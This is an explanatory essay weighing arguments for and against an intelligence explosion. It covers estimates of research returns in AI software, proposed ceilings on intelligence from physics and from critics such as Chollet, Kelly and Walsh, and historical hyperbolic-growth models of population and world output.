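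The reader has the better argument about Vinge's Singularity, because Vinge's definition requires a superhuman mind but no particular growth curve. If r stayed at 1.2 for ten doublings and then fell to 0.8, the technology would improve a thousandfold in about six years before it began to slow. Whether that produced a superhuman mind would depend on how far the machines were from that level at the start. How long r stays above 1 matters much more for Good's explosion.

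Doubling A is also not the same as doubling intelligence. A thousandfold rise in A could mean a thousand times as many researchers of the same quality, which is closer to Vinge's weak superhumanity than to his strong kind. The commenter who defended the models admitted that they don't show that machines would become orders of magnitude smarter than humans, but thought that orders of magnitude more intellectual labour would have much the same practical effect and might also lead to rapid gains in intelligence.

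### What is r for AI software?

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast a technology has improved with how fast the research effort has grown. In a simple example from Eth and Davidson, the typical family of algorithms for problems with large amounts of data became about 28% more efficient each year. The number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4. Eth and Davidson warn against putting much trust in this estimate, because the number of programmers and graduates is only a crude measure of research on algorithms.

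The best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program. Its developers record how much each change improves its play and how many tests they run to find them. Epoch AI converted the improvements into the amount of extra computing that would have had the same effect, and used the number of tests to measure research effort. It estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This points to a slowdown, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 1.12, so the data don't rule out acceleration.

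Epoch AI also studied four other kinds of software: image recognition programs; reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error; solvers for logical puzzles; and linear programming, a method for planning problems. All the central estimates exceeded 1, but none was significantly above it. In each field the researchers had only one figure for progress, an average growth rate over several years, and they measured effort by counting the people who wrote relevant papers. They describe this method as clearly far from perfect.

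| Field | Estimate of r | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish chess program | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) | Chess programs may not resemble AI research |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8–2.4) | Measures the cost of training a system, not of running it |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Measures how much data a program needs to learn |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | One average growth rate |
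| Logical puzzle solvers | 3.5 | One average growth rate |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 | Counts programmers and graduates |
| US economy as a whole | 0.25–0.32 | Covers much more than software |

Bloom and his colleagues found an economy-wide figure of 0.32, and Epoch AI's attempt to reproduce their result gave 0.25. If improving AI were like improving the economy as a whole, an explosion driven by software would be impossible. The evidence from software is more favourable, but it comes from very different fields.

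Several of the software estimates also measure how efficiently systems are trained, but the formal test requires a measure of how efficiently finished systems run. In that test, a doubling of A means that the same computers can do twice as much research. A method that halves the computing needed to train a system doesn't necessarily reduce the computing needed to run it. Developers can use the savings to train a larger and more capable system, but then someone has to estimate how much extra research the larger system does.

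Epoch AI and the team of Eth and Davidson draw different conclusions from much the same figures. Epoch AI gives most weight to chess, which has the best data, and finds no strong evidence that software alone could drive an explosion. Eth and Davidson give more weight to image recognition because it is more like the leading AI systems. They then raise their estimate of r to allow for two things missing from the data. Improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompts and tools, might as much as double r, and new abilities might double it again. This brings their best guess to between 1 and 4.

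Eth and Davidson then reduce it to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers made all the past progress while their computers were rapidly improving, and an explosion driven by software alone would not have that help. These corrections are mostly judgement, and each is larger than the gap between the chess and image recognition estimates. The resulting range extends well to either side of 1, so it leaves open whether progress would speed up or slow down. They nevertheless think it at least decently likely that an explosion would follow if machines took over all AI research and nobody intervened.

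The most recent assessment, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), concludes that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote it, as did employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. It cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high after machines took over all the research, and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

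That date depends on the starting speed as much as on r. If λ is 1.4, β is 1 and the first doubling takes four and a half months, the formula gives a tenfold increase in pace after about 17 months. If the first doubling takes 12 months instead, the tenfold increase takes about 45 months. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the finding rests on limited data and simplified models.

Ho and Whitfill (2025) produced the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, but they are much more cautious about them. They consider the data weak, partly because they had to assume that software improved at a constant rate. They also warn against applying Jones's law far outside the conditions where it has been observed. Automation could multiply the number of researchers many times within a few years, and there are no past data on the effects of such an increase.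 They calculate that a shortage of computing power for experiments could cut the effective returns to about a third, or roughly 0.4 to 0.6, well below the threshold. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, similarly find that an r above 1 is not enough for an intelligence explosion if extra researchers cannot make up for scarce computing power.

A single r may also hide the difference between gains in efficiency, which make a new model cheaper to run than the old one, and gains in capability, which let it do things the old one could not. Eth and Davidson treat new capabilities as a bonus that raises r. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models efficiency and capability with separate returns, and in its model an explosion occurs only if both are above 1. With returns of 1.5 for efficiency and 0.8 for capability,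 for instance, there would be no explosion, but a study that measured only efficiency would predict one. Most published estimates measure only efficiency.

Even a perfect estimate of r would hold only for the time it was measured. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall eventually, because a fixed set of computers must have some maximum performance, and r is zero once software reaches it. They see no good reason for that maximum to be only slightly above the level of the first machines that can do all AI research. Their guess is reasonable, but past data cannot confirm it.

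Better evidence would have to come from AI companies. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing their progress. They also propose testing how much of the apparent progress in software comes from better training data. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide their research spending among staff, computing for experiments and computing to run AI systems that do research. Without those figures, outsiders have to estimate research effort by counting authors and graduates.

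## Is there a ceiling on intelligence?

If intelligence has a maximum, gains would have to stop there, even if each one made the next easier. Critics who argue for a ceiling make three claims that people often confuse: that a maximum exists, that it lies close to the human level, and that "more intelligent" has no single meaning, so there is no scale along which intelligence could keep increasing. A maximum just above the best humans would rule out most of what Vinge predicted, while a very distant one would hardly affect his predictions.

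### How far away are the physical limits?

The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) pointed out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that the laws of physics will limit any thinking machine. But he added that an electronic machine's limits are likely to be much higher than a brain's.

We can estimate how much higher from the energy that computing needs. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information (a single 0 or 1) always releases some heat. Before the erasure the bit could have been either 0 or 1, and afterwards it is always 0. Thermodynamics requires the lost distinction to reappear as disorder somewhere else. The minimum heat is

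E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, E is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. The brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, which would be enough for about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI theorist Marcus Hutter (2012) cites estimates that the brain performs between 10^15 and 10^16 operations a second. On the lower estimate, the limit is about seven million times higher than the brain's speed, which leaves room for almost 23 doublings.

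This figure is generous because a single operation, such as multiplying two numbers, takes many small logical steps and can involve many erasures. If each operation erases 1,000 bits and the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, the margin falls to about 700. A real computer also uses energy to move data, correct errors and run quickly.

Other simplifications make the limit look too low. A machine could run on 20 megawatts instead of 20 watts, which would give it a million times as much energy. Landauer's minimum also applies only to erasure, so a computer that could undo its steps instead of erasing them might, in principle, use less. The calculation does not measure how much intelligence the extra operations would add.

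The writer Kevin Kelly, who had interviewed Vinge in the 1990s, made a broader argument in "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" (2017). He wrote that temperature, space, time and speed all seem to be finite, so intelligence probably is too, and asked, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" But a limit on intelligence could be far above the human level. The centre of the Sun is about 50,000 times as hot as a living room, so even if temperature has a maximum, it is far above the temperatures we live at.

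Yudkowsky calls it a mistake to reason "bounded, therefore harmless" in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He notes that a supernova isn't infinitely hot, but a fireproof suit won't help anyone survive it. Hutter similarly expects physics to rule out infinite progress in finite time, but thinks today's computers are so far from the physical limits that reaching those limits would still transform the world. A sceptic therefore needs to show that the ceiling is low.

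### Hutter's most intelligent agent

Hutter's paper appeared in a journal issue devoted to replies to Chalmers. He was broadly sympathetic to the singularity but thought people had not asked carefully enough what it would mean for intelligence to explode.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure is an agent's average performance over all the environments it might face, with more weight on the simpler ones. Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one with a weight of 3/4 and a harder one with a weight of 1/4. An agent that scored 0.8 in the first and 0.4 in the second would have an intelligence of 0.7. No score can exceed 1, and the best possible agent in theory is called AIXI. No computer can run AIXI, because it would need infinite computing power, but machines could come closer and closer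 to it.

At face value, a ceiling on intelligence rules out an intelligence explosion. Hutter compares three worlds. In a world that contains only noughts and crosses, a player can learn a perfect strategy, after which more speed doesn't add intelligence. Perfect play also exists in a world of chess, but finding it by searching every line to the end would take far more computing than anyone has, so players can keep improving without reaching the limit. The real world is much richer than chess, so the limit may be even further away.

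Hutter also shows that a change of scale can easily produce an apparent singularity. Suppose a chess program's intelligence, I, rises steadily towards the maximum of 1. If we measure it as 1/(1 − I) instead, the same programs that were at 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 score 10, 100 and 1,000, and the score goes to infinity as I approaches 1. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible for chess, but he allows that in a competitive society a tiny advantage might decide who survives, much as a split second decides a race.

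This weakens any argument that depends only on the shape of a curve, including Walsh's. Walsh concedes that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and he assumes that somebody can find a reasonable scale. Vinge is concerned with what machines can do that people cannot, which can't be determined from either scale.

### Are humans close to the top?

Hutter doubted that humans were close to the maximum on his scale but could not rule it out. Walsh similarly saw no reason to think that human intelligence is near a limit, and little reason to think that the limit must be far above it.

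Walsh mentioned Dunbar's number, the estimate that a person can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships, as an example of a limit that might emerge in a complex system. But Dunbar's number comes from a correlation between brain size and group size among primates, which suggests that a bigger brain would have a higher limit. Engineers can enlarge a computer much more easily than brains can evolve to be bigger.

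Some evidence also suggests that evolution could have made humans more intelligent. Yudkowsky argues in his MIRI reply that human ancestors' brains would not have kept growing for millions of years unless the benefits of larger brains continued to outweigh their drawbacks. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that humans are probably close to the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation, because they started one soon, in evolutionary terms, after they became able to. Both arguments make it unlikely that human intelligence stopped just below the ceiling, though neither shows how high the ceiling is.

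François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles and Keras, a popular tool for building neural networks, has given the most developed argument that human intelligence is near a ceiling. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes a post in which Chollet describes intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He means the efficiency with which a mind turns experience into ideas that work in new situations. On this view, becoming more intelligent is like making a ball rounder, where further work hardly changes the ball once it is nearly round. Chollet thinks that people are already close to the optimum, and that they can mostly get machines' speed and perfect memory from external tools.

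Chollet's ARC puzzles once seemed to support him. People solved about 85% of the first set after seeing only a few examples of each puzzle, while AI systems did far worse. Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with much more computing power. Chollet wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated" (quoted in Willison, 2024). By 2026 ARC Prize had verified scores of about 98%. The models had trained on far more data than any person could read, so these scores don't refute the claim about efficiency, but they show that a less efficient learner can match people by learning from more data.

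Towell, a software developer, replies that tools cannot do everything a larger mind could. A notebook can store 500 facts, but its owner can still think about only a handful at once and may miss a pattern that involves all of them. His example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins from thousands of interactions. People had failed to do this for decades, even with supercomputers. The example is good evidence that machines can find patterns people miss, but it is weaker evidence about human intelligence as a whole, because people built AlphaFold.

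Even if Chollet is right, his ceiling applies only to learning efficiency. By his definition, two students who need the same number of examples to learn anything are equally intelligent. But if one of them reads a thousand times as fast and never forgets, nobody would expect them to achieve the same amount in a year.

### Walsh's other arguments

Walsh also doubted that passing the human level would set off a runaway. Copernicus and Darwin had shown that humans are less special than people had thought, so he saw no reason why human intelligence should be a tipping point. Proponents reply that humans are the only creatures able to design new intelligence. Walsh objected that this assumes humans are intelligent enough to design a machine that could start a runaway, which is the point in dispute.

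He was right that we need separate evidence that anyone can build such a machine. But the human level matters because humans currently do the research. Once machines can do it as well as humans, companies can add researchers by adding computers.

Walsh regarded his "meta-intelligence" argument as one of the strongest. Being good at a task is different from being able to improve how one learns. People learn chess or French much more easily than they learn to learn better. In 2016 the best neural networks recognised speech well but did nothing to improve neural networks. Walsh suggested that electronic brains might likewise get stuck at a fraction of their potential.

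This distinction was a stronger objection in 2016 than it is now. A speech recogniser could not write a better learning algorithm, but the leading models of 2026 do a substantial part of AI research. They might still fail to find deep improvements, but they can now practise machine learning itself.

Walsh used Vinge's example of a fast-thinking dog to argue that speed alone does not produce a better mind. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), which Hutter co-wrote, answers that a machine might also represent problems in more powerful ways and so surpass people in quality of thought. Yampolskiy's *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) replies to all six of Walsh's arguments, including the remaining one, about diminishing returns. Yampolskiy had made similar arguments a year before Walsh but still leaned towards expecting a singularity.

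Walsh expected machines to become superhuman within 30 or 40 years, though perhaps only because people had laboriously programmed them. He argued against an exponential runaway, so he accepted the central part of Vinge's definition but rejected the speed.

### Problems that no computer can solve

Some limits are mathematical. No program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. Walsh noted that faster hardware can never change this. A computer could solve other problems in principle, but the work grows so quickly with the size of the problem that even exponential improvements in hardware barely help.

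Suppose a machine has to find the right setting for a row of on-off switches and has no better method than trying every combination. Each extra switch doubles the number of combinations, so a computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more switches. If computers doubled in speed every two years, they could handle one more switch every two years.

The difficulty often disappears if a good answer is enough. Suppose the machine has a list of conditions. Each one names a position for three different switches and is met if at least one of the three is in its named position. Finding a setting that meets every condition may be hopelessly slow, but setting each switch by a coin flip meets seven-eighths of them on average, because all three switches in a condition land in the wrong position only one time in eight.

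Approximation has limits too. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Johan Håstad proved that no fast method can guarantee to satisfy noticeably more than seven-eighths of the conditions in every MAX-3SAT problem, even when all of them can be satisfied. His proof assumes that P differs from NP, which is widely believed but unproven. Walsh had this kind of limit in mind when he wrote that even a superhuman mind could not solve some classes of problem well. But Håstad's proof is about the worst cases, and practical problems usually have some structure that a program can exploit. For example, programs have found a route through 1.9 million of the world's towns and cities that is provably within 0.05% of the shortest one.

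The limits set by computational complexity also apply to people, so they don't prevent machines from surpassing them. Chess programs cannot play perfectly, yet they beat every human player. Computational complexity would support the sceptic only if good approximate solutions to the problem of designing better machines soon stopped improving, and nobody has shown that they do.

### Is any mind general?

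Chollet's 2017 essay made a more radical argument. Early readers knew it as "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", but Chollet now lists it on his website under the milder title "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion".

François Chollet argued that general intelligence does not exist. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. In his view, the intelligence of any species is specialized for its own way of life, and a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. He concluded that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture, and that nobody can increase it indefinitely by improving the brain alone.

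Yudkowsky answered with coin flips. If every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, then even after a thousand heads in a row the next flip is as likely to be tails, and no method of prediction beats guessing. That is the theorem in miniature. But the real world is full of regularities. For a coin with an unknown bias, an eighteenth-century rule gives

chance of heads = (M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

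after M heads and N tails. After four heads and no tails, it predicts heads with a probability of 5/6. With enough flips it will learn any fixed bias, so it is more general than a rule that always predicts 73% heads. But if heads and tails simply alternate, it stays close to 50%, while a person soon spots the pattern. A person is therefore more general than the rule, and a machine could be more general than a person, even though none of them would work in a world without patterns.

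This is a convincing answer to the theorem. Yudkowsky adds that humans have walked on the Moon, which natural selection never prepared them for, and that people could probably learn to control an octopus-like robot from inside it. Chollet could reply that people would need teachers, tools and a spacecraft. Chollet is right that a mind needs experience, but Yudkowsky points out that "some experience" might mean three days or thirty years, and the argument applies equally to both.

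Chollet also cited as evidence that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that no genius has ever had a brain a hundred times larger than normal or ten thousand times faster. He argued that the variation among humans is tiny compared with the difference between humans and chimpanzees, and that nobody watching the cleverest chimpanzee could have inferred that no ape would ever build a rocket. His favourite example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything humans had learned about the game.

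Go is an unusually favourable case for machine learning. Because its rules are exact, AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games against itself and score each one exactly. Nobody has a comparably exact simulator of biology or politics. AlphaGo Zero shows that human performance is not a ceiling in Go, but it doesn't show that a machine could surpass people in every field by thinking alone.

Chollet also argued that civilisation as a whole will create superhuman AI, and that no individual mind, human or artificial, could build a mind better than itself. Yudkowsky replied that groups can be much less than the sum of their members, citing a 1999 game in which the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who voted on their moves online. One game is weak evidence, though, and Kasparov had learned from generations of other players. The better reply is that an AI need not work alone,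 because thousands of copies could divide the work as a civilisation does.

*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) gives a formal argument similar to Chollet's. It measures a machine's intelligence by the largest infinite number of a certain kind that the machine can identify. If a designer knows its creation's code and knows that the creation believes only truths, the designer can work out everything the creation could identify and then name something larger, so the designer always ranks higher. The paper notes that this conclusion may fail if several designers collaborate. The argument also doesn't fit modern AI, because developers don't understand the networks they train and can't vouch for everything the networks produce.

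### Many kinds of intelligence

Kelly objected to the idea that intelligence can be measured on a single scale, as loudness can. If it could, he argued, we would be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla, and nobody can. A squirrel remembers where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person could do. Calculators and search engines already surpass people, each in a different respect. He concluded that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, and expected many new kinds of mind that would be different from ours but not superior.

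*Princeton CITP's Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* accepts that intelligence may well have many dimensions, but argues that comparisons can still make sense. A centre fielder in baseball, for example, has to run, throw, judge pitches and hit. Every professional centre fielder does all of these better than the essay's author, and is therefore a better centre fielder however we weigh the skills.

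The same holds for minds. If one mind scores 9 for mathematics and 3 for persuasion, and another scores 5 and 7, neither is more intelligent overall, but a mind that scores 10 and 9 surpasses both. A commenter on the Princeton essay objected that everyone knows which skills a centre fielder needs, whereas nobody has a complete list for intelligence. Without that list, it is hard to show that one mind is superior, but Vinge's definition concerns intellectual work, and employers can compare people and machines one job at a time.

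Kelly therefore also needs to show that no single mind could be better at everything. He appeals to the engineering rule that no design can be the best in every respect, so a Swiss army knife is worse at each job than a specialised tool. He adds that after 200 years of industry, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task.

The trade-off is real at a fixed size and cost, but a workshop can contain a better version of every tool on the knife, and a computer can store thousands of specialised programs and choose among them. Software is also much easier to combine than cranes and sewing machines. Kelly's prediction describes the AI of 2026 fairly well, since its abilities are still uneven, but he has given no reason why they must stay uneven.

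Part of his case reappears in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), by Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun. They question whether humans are general at all and consider artificial general intelligence a flawed goal. But they propose a superhuman alternative, so they do not deny that AI could surpass people.

Kelly also argued that only something very like brain tissue could think like a human at a practical speed and cost. This may be true, but a superhuman mind need not think like a human. He found no evidence that AI's performance, as opposed to the resources spent on it, doubled at regular intervals. METR's time-horizon measurements have since provided some, at least for software work.

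Kelly said in 2017 that he could be wrong and that the chance of some kind of AI singularity was greater than zero. He has kept his main idea, and in *three modes of cognition* he divides human-like intelligence into reasoning from knowledge, a sense of the physical world, and continuous memory and learning. But he now credits language models with "a type of super-smartness" in reasoning from knowledge.

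### Which kinds of "unbounded" survive?

| What "unbounded" might mean | Do the objections defeat it? |
|---|---|
| Infinite intelligence at a finite date | Yes, because matter and energy are finite |
| Exponential growth for ever | Yes, for the same reason |
| A mind that can solve every problem | Yes, because some problems have no general solution and others take too long |
| A single scale with no top, as in "an IQ of 10,000" | Largely, because nobody has such a scale and Hutter's has a maximum |
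| Minds far better than the best humans at all intellectual work | No, unless the ceiling is low or trade-offs prevent it |
| Human-like minds that run much faster | No, even if human thought is already close to the best possible |

Vinge's argument requires only one of the last two rows. Good's intelligence explosion requires even less breadth of ability, since skill at designing machines would be enough to start it.

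A low ceiling on intelligence would most weaken Vinge's claim that people could not understand the world after the Singularity. Strong superhumanity would be impossible, and machines could surpass people only in speed, memory and numbers. Hutter thought this unlikely, but noted that in such a world people might understand what the machines did by recording it and replaying it in slow motion.

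## Does the history of growth point to a singularity?

A long record of hyperbolic growth would make runaway growth easier to believe in, and in 1960 world population seemed to have one. That November, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot forecast in *Science* that population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. In early October 2026, five weeks before that date, the world has a little over eight billion people.

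### The doomsday forecast

Von Foerster's team collected 24 estimates of world population between the birth of Christ and 1958, and fitted this formula to them:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the date in years. The exponent is so close to 1 that N is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. Population therefore doubles whenever half of the remaining time has passed.

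The team's explanation was that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at surviving and grow faster. Most other animals compete for food, so their growth slows as their numbers rise. The team expected technology to keep feeding everyone until people were "squeezed to death". TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* repeated that phrase and called the equations earnest. The economist David Roodman thinks the forecast was tongue in cheek, since the team dated it to a Friday the 13th.

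| Year | Population in the formula | Estimated population | Yearly growth in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 million | 170 million | 0.05% |
| 1750 | 680 million | 720 million | 0.4% |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 8.2 billion | 53% |

For more than thirty years the formula, if anything, underestimated population. Umpleby wrote in *Science* in 1987 that population was "still ahead of schedule", and Willms reported in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that it was still ahead in 1994. Soon afterwards population failed to follow the curve's sharp upward turn.

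The trend had started to break much earlier. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) notes that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Growth slowed because women in most of the world had fewer children as living standards rose, not because of famine or crowding. The formula made no allowance for this drop in births. It would have failed eventually anyway, because women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of humanity. Even if each had a baby every year, population could not grow by 53%.

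The date was also less certain than the team's margin of five and a half years either way suggested. *End of the world in 2026?* points out that a doomsday around 2100, with an exponent of 1.17, also fits reasonably well.

### People and ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave the curve a better economic explanation. Collins (2013), in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*, summarizes it: more people have more ideas, and when most people live close to subsistence, better technology soon leads to a larger population instead of a richer one.

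The first step works because everyone can use the same idea at once, whereas only a few people can farm the same field. Suppose every million people improve technology by 0.01% a year, and population grows as fast as technology. A population of ten million then grows by 0.1% a year and one of twenty million by 0.2%, so the growth rate is proportional to the population, as in von Foerster's formula.

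Kremer found that growth was roughly proportional to population until 1950, according to an Equitable Growth summary. He also found that among societies isolated from one another, those that started with more people progressed faster. The second finding is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on estimates of world population, but the societies also differed in climate, crops and animals.

Kremer's account helps explain why the 1960 forecast failed. A larger population may still improve technology faster, but better technology now mostly makes people richer rather than more numerous. Later authors therefore looked at economic output instead of population.

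### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, suggested that the economy usually grows at a constant rate and very occasionally switches to a much faster one, rather than accelerating smoothly. He tested this on estimates of world output since two million BC, most of which the economist Brad De Long had derived from population figures.

In the May 2000 version, the best-fitting hyperbola had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. A combination of three exponential modes, using a formula that let each transition be sudden or gradual, had an average error of 1.7%.

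| Mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Speed compared with the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | About 150 times the growth of animal brains |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | About 140 times |

If the next mode is faster by one of the same three factors, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson estimated when this might start by assuming the economy grows by a similar amount in each mode. Two of his three comparisons gave 1976 and 1996, which had already passed, and the third gave 2072. A slightly different assumption gave 2067, 2075 and 2120.

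The three factors agree well, but there are only three, and one of them concerns animal brains instead of an economy. Hanson's other model, which added four modes together, gave possible doubling times from 18 days to four years. It also did better than the model he preferred when he fitted both to data up to 1900 and tested how well they predicted the growth of output by 2000. It predicted growth by a factor of 35 and his preferred model predicted 22, while the true figure was 37.

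The preferred model has also performed poorly since then. Its formula implies that the world economy should have grown between 5% and 6% a year from 2000 to 2019. On Roodman's figures, output grew only about 3.7% a year, doubling over the whole period.

### Roodman's explosion in 2047

Roodman returned to the smooth curve. He studied gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BC to 2019. The core of his model is

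growth rate = s × y^B

where y is gross world product and s is a constant. A B of 0 gives exponential growth, and a B of 1 gives the hyperbolic growth of Kremer's account. In his technical paper, Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of the economy then raises its growth rate by about 46%. Any B above 0 leads to infinity at a finite date.

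Roodman also added random shocks, so that a plague or an early invention could change everything that came after it. He hoped this would make infinite growth possible rather than inevitable, but it made little difference. Starting from 2019, the model gives a median date of 2047 for the explosion, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that it never happens. Davidson writes in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model also gives a 50% chance that the world economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043.

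These probabilities assume that the model is right, and Roodman found signs that it isn't. He fitted it to the data up to each date and compared its forecast with what happened next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, and all four figures since 1990 were low in the forecast range. If the model were right, the errors would be scattered evenly, but it underestimated growth in the nineteenth century and overestimated it in recent decades.

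A simple calculation shows how much this matters. On a smooth curve of this kind,

years until infinity = 1 / (B × growth rate)

With a B of 0.55, an economy that will reach infinity in 28 years must already be growing by about 6.5% a year. At the actual 3.7% it would need about 50 years, which moves the date from 2047 to about 2069. If growth stays at 3.7%, the date will always be about 50 years away.

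The doubling times in *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post that uses De Long's figures, show the same slowdown. Output took about 1,000 years to double after the year 0, and later doublings took roughly 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975, the next took 20 years, and the one after that took even longer.

Roodman took his model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is unstable and might grow enormously or collapse, not as a literal forecast. When he added natural resources that production uses up, his simulated economy exploded and then crashed. He considered AI the most plausible cause of another explosion, but his data do not test that.

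### Garfinkel's objections

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, doubted that anyone could know the early growth rates well enough to fit a curve. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel also examined several archaeological datasets and found that the best-supported ones were at least weakly in tension with hyperbolic growth.

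A 50% error in one population estimate can remove the acceleration. Kremer's series has 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, population doubled about every 1,850 years before the year 1 and every 1,140 years afterwards, which looks like acceleration. But if there were 255 million people in the year 1, the doubling times become about 1,670 and 2,040 years, and growth slows down. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who defended the hyperbolic view in the discussion below Garfinkel's post, agreed that an error of this size was easily possible.

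Garfinkel thought a single transition around the industrial revolution explained the evidence at least as well. As an example, he gave the economic historian Robert Allen's explanation, in which expanding trade made English wages unusually high, so employers had a strong reason to buy labour-saving machines. England also had cheap coal to run them. The new industries then made further inventions worth funding, and the change spread to other countries. On this account, growth sped up because several unusual conditions occurred together in one place, and nothing guarantees that it will speed up again.

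Christiano replied that growth has clearly accelerated since 1500, the only long period with reliable data. He also thought that a model with several growth modes should fit better because it has more adjustable parameters. This is a reasonable argument for trying the simpler model first, but it doesn't make up for the lack of reliable data before 1500. The reliable period also includes the industrial revolution, so any account of that event will fit the acceleration.

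In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B is 1, when, as Roodman correctly noted, any value above 0 produces a singularity. But he accepted that growth might have accelerated in separate episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that all of them are over. He added that episodes are not necessarily reassuring, because if Hanson's pattern continued, an economy that doubled every two weeks might change growth mode again within days.

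### Countdown charts and S-curves

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil used a much longer history, from the origin of life to the personal computer. He plotted the time between each major event and the next against how long ago the event happened. On logarithmic axes, the points fall close to a straight line, with the gaps getting shorter towards the present. He included fifteen lists of events by different authors to show that he had not picked the events himself.

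Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster who had gathered much of this data, drew the opposite conclusion. In "The Singularity Myth" (2006) he argued that natural growth follows an S-curve, speeding up at first and then slowing as it approaches a ceiling. His fit to the milestones suggested that the pace of change had peaked around 1990.

The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like exponential growth. If something starts at 1 and initially grows by about 2% a year, after 35 years it will have reached 1.99 if its ceiling is 100 and 2.01 if its ceiling is 1,000. Nobody could tell the two curves apart with historical data. Modis is therefore right that a rising curve doesn't rule out a ceiling, but nobody can tell from the curve where the ceiling is. In 1920 the biologists Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed fitted an S-curve to the population of the United States and put its maximum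 at about 197 million, but the country now has well over 300 million people.

Kurzweil accepted that each technology follows an S-curve, but argued that a new one takes over when the old one slows, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. This has happened repeatedly in computing, but that does not show that there will always be a successor.

The milestones are weaker evidence than either man's curve suggests. People know far more about recent events than about distant ones, so they list many milestones for the last century and only a few for a hundred million years of evolution. If a historian lists one event from a million years ago, one from half a million, one from a quarter of a million and so on, the points will form a perfectly straight line on Kurzweil's chart whatever the events were. Using fifteen lists doesn't solve this, because all fifteen authors look back from the same present.

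A much older example shows how much the projected date can depend on which events are included. According to Roodman's technical paper, François Meyer argued in 1947 that history was accelerating, citing upswings in 4500 BC, 550 BC, AD 1100 and AD 1750. Each gap between upswings is about 60% shorter than the one before, and if that pattern continues, the gaps shrink to zero in about 2190. Without the upswing of 550 BC, the same calculation gives a date of about 1835, more than a century before Meyer wrote.

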